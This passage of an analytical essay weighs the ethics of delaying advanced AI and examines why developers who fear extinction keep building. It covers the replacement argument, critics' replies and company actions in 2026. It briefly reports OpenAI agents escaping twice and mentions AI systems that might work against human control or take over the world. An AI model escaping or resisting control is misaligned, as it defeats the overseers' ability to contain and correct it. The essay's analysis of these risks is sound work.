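People's interests also differ so much that no single launch date could suit both a healthy young adult and a seriously ill patient. Bostrom puts the young adult's chance of dying in a given year at between 0.05% and 0.08%. To someone that healthy who cared only about surviving, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by about a tenth of a percentage point. For a patient who has a one-in-ten chance of dying within the year and whom AI would certainly save, the delay would have to cut the risk by about nine or ten points.

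Bostrom thinks the case for speed is stronger because the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and the most to gain, and many ethical views give extra weight to the worst off. Jones likewise finds that poorer people should be more willing to accept the risks of AI-driven growth. But both arguments assume that the benefits would reach these people. An expensive treatment might take decades to reach a village without a clinic, and if the poorest got cures late or not at all, they would face the same risk of extinction as the rich for much less benefit.

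The people making the decisions may also be unusually willing to take risks. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher one. Each of them will die of old age, which doesn't threaten humanity as a whole, so a chief executive hoping to escape death might take a risk that would be foolish for the species.

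### Future generations

The calculations so far include only people who are already alive. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who might exist in the future also count, even though what we do now affects which people will exist. Extinction would then mean the loss of far more than 8.3 billion lives, because it would also prevent every life that would have followed.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is one of the best-known papers on this question. He now summarises it as arguing that, on an impersonal view, even a very long delay in technology can in theory be the best choice if it lowers the risk to humanity's survival. If humanity could flourish for another billion years, delaying a great technology by a year would lose at most a billionth of that future. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it, as much as a delay of 10 million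 years would lose. On this view, speed would hardly matter compared with safety, even if a cure for all disease were at stake.

The 2003 and 2026 papers reach different conclusions because they count different people, so the difference doesn't mean Bostrom changed his mind. *Superintelligence 27*, an online guide to part of his 2014 book, already notes that a person-affecting view favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century.

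The person-affecting view is appealing because a child who dies of leukaemia loses something, while a person who is never conceived does not. But a strict version has the strange implication that humanity's end would be no loss if everyone alive agreed to have no more children and spend the savings on themselves. It would also ignore children born next year, even if AI killed them in 2035. And counting only the years existing people have left ignores that many of them want their families and the world to outlast them.

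Jones seems to find an exception to the rule that caring about the future favours caution. He takes a case where γ is 2 and AI makes people infinitely rich, and lowers the discount rate until distant generations count for nearly as much as the present one. If AI brings only wealth, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, in line with the rule. But if AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. Jones attributes this rise to the very large number of people in future generations who would also live longer.

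This result again depends on society having to adopt AI now or never. In Jones's model, a society that rejects AI keeps its old death rate forever, so every later generation misses out on longer lives. If a safer version could arrive fifty years later, nearly all of those generations would live longer anyway, without today's risk. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered.

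Future people can affect the decision even for someone who doesn't believe in a billion-year future. Suppose someone is unsure how much future people matter, and decides that losing all of them would be only as bad as losing everyone alive today. Extinction would then be twice as bad as it would be if only people alive today counted. Even if AI would end all deaths, lowering the risk of extinction by 0.4 percentage points would be enough to justify a year's delay.

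## Why developers who fear extinction keep building

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's whole future in double digits. When he announced the move, he wrote that the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI don't currently justify the danger of any company, including Anthropic, developing superintelligence. He thinks the only viable defence for developing it is that somebody else might do so anyway.

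Most of the developers who fear extinction and explain themselves in public give some version of this defence. It is known as the replacement argument:

1. If we stop, others will build superintelligence anyway.
2. We are more careful than they are.
3. A company at the frontier can influence the law and its rivals' safety practices.
4. So our taking part lowers the total risk.

The argument also assumes that taking part doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel the gains.

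### How joining could lower the risk

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic thinks there would be a 2% chance of extinction if every developer waited until alignment was much better understood. She thinks the chance is 20% if the race continues without Anthropic, and 16% if it continues with Anthropic, because one of the leading companies is then careful and the others copy some of what it does. (All these numbers are invented.)

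| What happens | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Everyone waits | 2% |
| The race continues with Anthropic | 16% |
| The race continues without Anthropic | 20% |

She can believe that building superintelligence now is terrible for the world, since it is eight times as dangerous as waiting, and also that Anthropic's taking part saves 4% of humanity on average, or about 330 million people. These beliefs are consistent because the first compares racing with waiting, while the second compares a race that includes Anthropic with one that doesn't.

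Her conclusion depends most on the first premise. If Anthropic stopped, the shock might persuade governments and rivals to stop too. She should want the company to carry on if the chance of that is below about 22%, and to stop if it is higher. With a 10% chance, the risk after Anthropic stopped would be 0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 20%, or 18.2%. With a 30% chance, it would be 14.6%.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, has taken a similar view, speaking only for himself. He said that if an AI might be able to take over the world and might want to, he would decide whether to pause based on what a pause could accomplish. Announcing a pause might create the political will for serious regulation, or people might laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and continue the race.

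Changing the assumption about speed can also reverse the result. If competition from Anthropic made everyone hurry, and this added five percentage points to the risk, the total with Anthropic in the race would be 21% instead of 16%. Even if the researcher accepted all three premises, they would then have to conclude that the company increases the risk.

### The case from inside Anthropic

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. If powerful AI will arrive whatever anyone does, but disaster can be avoided, then it matters a great deal who builds it.

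In January he wanted companies to take safety measures voluntarily, which he called "a no-brainer". He was warier of government regulation because he thought it could destroy economic value, backfire, or coerce people who doubted the risks and might turn out to be right. He therefore favoured limited rules, but was open to much stronger action if there was better evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

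In his November essay, Amodei explains how one careful company is supposed to make the others safer, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He describes a similar effect among customers and in the media.

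Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, though it can also do more to raise its competitors' standards. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but he doesn't estimate how much the company has sped up the race, so readers can't check whether the gains outweigh the harm.

Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Unlike Carlsmith, he counts the benefits as part of the case for going ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters because Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

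Carlsmith is more pessimistic about safety. He spent much of a year writing up the most promising plan he could find, which he summarises as either getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. Those systems would have faults, people would struggle to check their work, and some might be working against human control. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing, or playing an important part in, human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who works there should face this.

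He nevertheless thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. He sensibly cautions that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. If many of them would be researching safety at universities or working for regulators, a world without Anthropic would look better than one in which they had simply disappeared.

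Carlsmith believes that someone can do good inside a harmful institution, as a safety inspector might at a badly run chemical plant, so his own decision doesn't depend on whether Anthropic is good for the world. He mentions Hubinger as someone whose work at Anthropic seems right to him. This defence helps people who work on alignment much more than those who make the models more capable, as Coxon did, because making models more capable directly adds to the danger. People who do that work have to argue that the company lowers the total risk.

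Another objection is that every developer can reason this way. If each company continues because the others will, the reasoning itself keeps the race going, and all of them would do better to follow the policy they would want everyone to follow. Carlsmith replies that some competitors say they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does, so they wouldn't match Anthropic's restraint. His reply is sound if those competitors mean it, but it gives no reason to refuse an agreement with competitors who would keep one.

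### What the critics dispute

Coxon thought Anthropic was more cautious than OpenAI, but not cautious enough. According to *'AI could kill all humans!' warns Anthropic executive* (Clarke, 2026), Coxon doesn't think any company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. In the example, he could agree that 16% is better than 20% and still say nobody should accept it.

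In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone if you can do it more safely than your competitors. He argues that anyone who takes on this responsibility also takes on a greater one, to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". In the example, that means working to get everyone to wait, and not being satisfied with reducing the risk from 20% to 16%.

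Soares thinks Amodei is failing in this duty. In September the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he really believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei responded by insisting that Coxon hadn't mainly been expressing concern about Anthropic, a claim Coxon rejected almost immediately. The closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". He has been much more direct in his essays, but far more people watch television interviews than read long essays about AI policy. If a company justifies its existence partly by its influence, what its leader tells a large audience matters.

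In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) draws on his own experience to attack the argument. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before writing the letter. He believes the company was founded on a sincere premise and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he noticed that anyone who thinks Anthropic is the most trustworthy developer has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and therefore to compromise on safety whenever caution might let a rival overtake it.

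According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do any research on making models more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. He thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers stronger models to learn from.

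He also points out that the second premise gives Anthropic a reason to think badly of its competitors. The better its staff think of OpenAI, the harder it is for them to justify their own work. This is a serious problem for the argument, because distrust can prevent an agreement to wait, which would make everyone safer. Suppose there would be a 25% chance of such an agreement without Anthropic, and that Anthropic's distrust reduces that chance to zero. The risk is then 15.5% without the company and 16% with it, so its greater care has not reduced the overall risk. If Anthropic instead used its position to create a 10% chance of agreement where there was none, the risk with it in the race would fall to 14.6%.

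In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defends working at a careful company, although he thinks a global pause offers the best chance of survival. SURA is his name for the view that the only ethical course is to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. It implies that careful companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, and that their worried employees should quit. Alexander objects that the view offers no plan if the race continues.

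His fallback, if no global pause comes in time, is for careful companies to "burn the lead". A company that is six months ahead of a reckless rival could stop for nearly six months, use its very advanced AI for alignment research, and release a safer superintelligence before the rival caught up. He calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better.

The fallback works only if the developer has a lead it can use up. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic is following a version of this plan and expects it to end up with a lead of less than a month. That would leave very little time to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years without success. Racing harder to extend the lead would also bring the dangerous moment closer, unless rivals failed to keep up.

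### What the companies did in 2026

In February Anthropic removed from its safety charter a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks. Clarke reported that Anthropic justified the change with the replacement argument that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall.

In November, Amodei said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, which is a much weaker promise than the old pledge. The company could fail to control a particular model but still believe that someone will eventually work out how, in which case it would have had to halt under the old pledge but not under the new promise. Outsiders also can't tell when Amodei's beliefs have changed enough for the promise to apply.

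The removal shows that Anthropic's leaders take the first premise seriously enough to base policy on it. But a company that found its pledge commercially inconvenient could have given the same explanation, so the decision doesn't show which reason mattered more.

The July letter from 1,171 employees of frontier companies is better evidence about the first premise. *Pacing the Frontier* requests American support for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Clarke described it as a call for Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, which is more than it requests. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down, and some may not want to use it yet.

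*More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives at competing companies signed the letter, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. This counts against the idea that everyone outside Anthropic is determined to race. But the letter also says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". So the signatories accept that others will continue if one company stops, but not that others would still continue if all of them could stop together.

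In August OpenAI stopped some of its training without waiting for anyone else. *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models OpenAI planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs continued. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources towards safety.

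OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company can slow down on its own for a short time. It is weaker evidence about whether a company would stop for fear of extinction, because OpenAI was repairing its own security after a break-in. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the July break-in had caught the company's officials unaware. Almost any business would stop a production line after an accident like that. The repairs proved inadequate. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents escaped again in September and that the company paused training a second time.

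The second escape seems to support Anthropic's belief that it is more careful than OpenAI, although Anthropic has had break-ins of its own and was slow to notice them. Anthropic may still be more careful than OpenAI, but that is a low standard when the danger is extinction.

### Calls to slow down

In January, Amodei was still waiting for stronger evidence, but in September he called for a slower pace. He wrote that he had been convinced by AI's growing ability to build its successors and by the break-in at Hugging Face. He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the limited models of that time to make later ones safe would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more about alignment from today's models.

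Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. He added that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

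Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. An agreement that held everyone at their current pace would suit whoever was in front. Yet Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, responded favourably to the proposal. Their support required no sacrifice at that stage, but it is the opposite of what one would expect from the first premise.

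Anthropic has since taken steps that put it at some disadvantage. Zarkesh credits it with delaying its next big pretraining run and moving a substantial number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety. He doubts that the company is good for the world, which makes his account more convincing than Anthropic's own would be. These steps are also in some tension with the reason the company gave in February for dropping its pledge. If Anthropic can delay for some time without losing its position, then rivals don't take over as soon as a careful company slows down, and the question becomes how long it can delay.

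The evidence is mixed on the third premise, that being at the frontier brings influence. In November Amodei pointed out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. CA23 opposes Anthropic's strategy but lists influence over policy and probable improvements in competitors' safety practices among the points in the strategy's favour.

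That influence lowers the risk only if the company uses it to get better rules than there would otherwise have been, and it hasn't always pushed for strong ones. In October someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that staff were still working out whether they could turn them into legal language. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

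On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they describe their belief in human empowerment as "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits" on superintelligence. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and say AI is already helping with treatments for disease, among other things.

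They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. OpenAI had already published its models' results on a closely related measure, without any assurance that competitors would do the same. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch", but noted that OpenAI might prefer this yardstick because it would help the company compete. He worried that Anthropic would find perfectly reasonable arguments against almost any mechanism, and that even Anthropic might be unable to separate those arguments from its own interests.

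Anthropic responded within days with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The criticism is probably fair, since Zarkesh himself had called the measure only a very rough indicator of the harm a model can do. The better test is whether Anthropic accepts some other imperfect limit that reduces its lead.

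What China would do remains uncertain. Amodei argues against stopping because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, although in his November essay he also welcomes American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that people who truly feared both outcomes would at least raise the idea of an international treaty. By that standard, Amodei's position became more convincing in September, when he made coordination with authoritarian governments part of his plan.

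### Money and status

People can believe the replacement argument and also have other reasons for staying. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a researcher who recognises the danger may reason that OpenAI would probably destroy the world without them, and that if OpenAI closed, Google would do it. Meanwhile, they can earn a six- or seven-figure salary and mix with important people. The essay treats this as only part of the explanation for most developers.

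The financial incentive is large. Carlsmith acknowledges that a decision in favour of safety, especially one to drop out of the race, can cost employees who hold shares a lot of money. He accepted shares anyway, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom, security and family. Another Anthropic employee has made a binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity. Such a pledge reduces the personal reward but doesn't remove the incentive, because a donor who wants to do good with the money still wants the shares to rise.

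It is much harder to show how far money changes people's decisions. One of Carlsmith's colleagues said they had hardly ever thought about the value of their shares when arguing for things that would cost Anthropic money. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, which is true, but it also means introspection can't settle the question. Money is a better explanation for why the industry as a whole keeps building than for why its most frightened members do, since many of them could earn a good living elsewhere.

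The same colleague thought other pressures were stronger, including a stable, high-status job, friends' opinions, and the pleasure of being in the know. Ivan Vendrov, who was at Anthropic three years before he wrote *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), remembers a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him there. He says it has since spread across the San Francisco Bay Area, along with rumours of huge funding rounds and gossip about inner circles. Zarkesh didn't realise how much motivated reasoning he had been doing until he had left and had hundreds of conversations with people outside the company. These are only a few people's recollections, and someone who has left has a reason to believe that leaving was right. But insiders who stayed describe similar social pressures, which makes the accounts more credible.

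### Curiosity and inevitability

Musk is the clearest example of a developer who openly gives curiosity as a reason. After warning that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes", he founded an AI company. In June 2025 he said that AI was happening with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but said that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Carlsmith also expected to learn a lot at Anthropic, but he wanted to use what he learned to make AI safer.

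Musk's version of the argument has only the first premise, "It will happen anyway." In these remarks, he doesn't claim that he would be more careful than others or that his company would lower the risk. The premise can at most show that joining does no extra harm. Even that is doubtful for the founder of a major company, because a new competitor puts pressure on all the others.

Ordinary employees can more plausibly say that their choice makes little difference, but even a small effect on an enormous risk can matter. If a researcher's work raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, expected deaths would rise by about 8,300. It is also inconsistent for anyone to argue both that the world is safer because they joined and that nothing would change if they left.

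A few people don't need the replacement argument because they don't think human extinction would be so bad. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would really be terrible if humans were "not the final form of intelligent life in the universe". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. *Making Sense of the Death Race* presents such views as rare, and they can't explain the behaviour of someone like Hubinger, who says he is trying to prevent extinction.

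### Self-deception

*Making Sense of the Death Race* offers several psychological explanations. Founders tend to be optimists, and inventors often fall in love with ideas that won't work. Some die of their own inventions, like Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer killed by an exploding engine in 1930. People can also, as Mudd argued, know about the danger without feeling it. Before founding OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". The essay takes the joke as a sign that he didn't fully believe what he was saying.

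That may be right about a joke from 2015, but it is less convincing about the staff who have since sought counselling over their fears. The essay's point about habit is stronger. Bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, and Hubinger's 10% in a decade is 10,000 times that limit. Colleagues who exchange such figures every day may stop finding them shocking.

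Other professions have grown used to needless danger. For more than two decades, anaesthetists accepted a death rate about a hundred times the rate they later achieved, apparently because it was low by the standards of surgery. They reduced it in the 1980s by adopting simple monitoring standards.

The essay also argues that people who truly understood the danger didn't start AI companies, and that the people who started them had convinced themselves it would be fine. This is nearly circular, because it treats the decision to build as evidence that the builder didn't understand the danger. A weaker version is more plausible. Among people who worry about extinction, those who find the replacement argument convincing are the most likely to join a frontier developer, and those who stop believing it are the most likely to leave. Wide agreement inside Anthropic is therefore poor evidence that the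 argument is correct.

A practical way to tell a reason from an excuse is to see what people do when the reason weakens. If developers keep building because they can't trust rivals to slow down, they should become more willing to accept limits as those rivals show they will do the same. Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's delayed training run are steps in that direction. If the companies reach a limit they can verify and then find new grounds for refusing it, the replacement argument will no longer explain why they continue.
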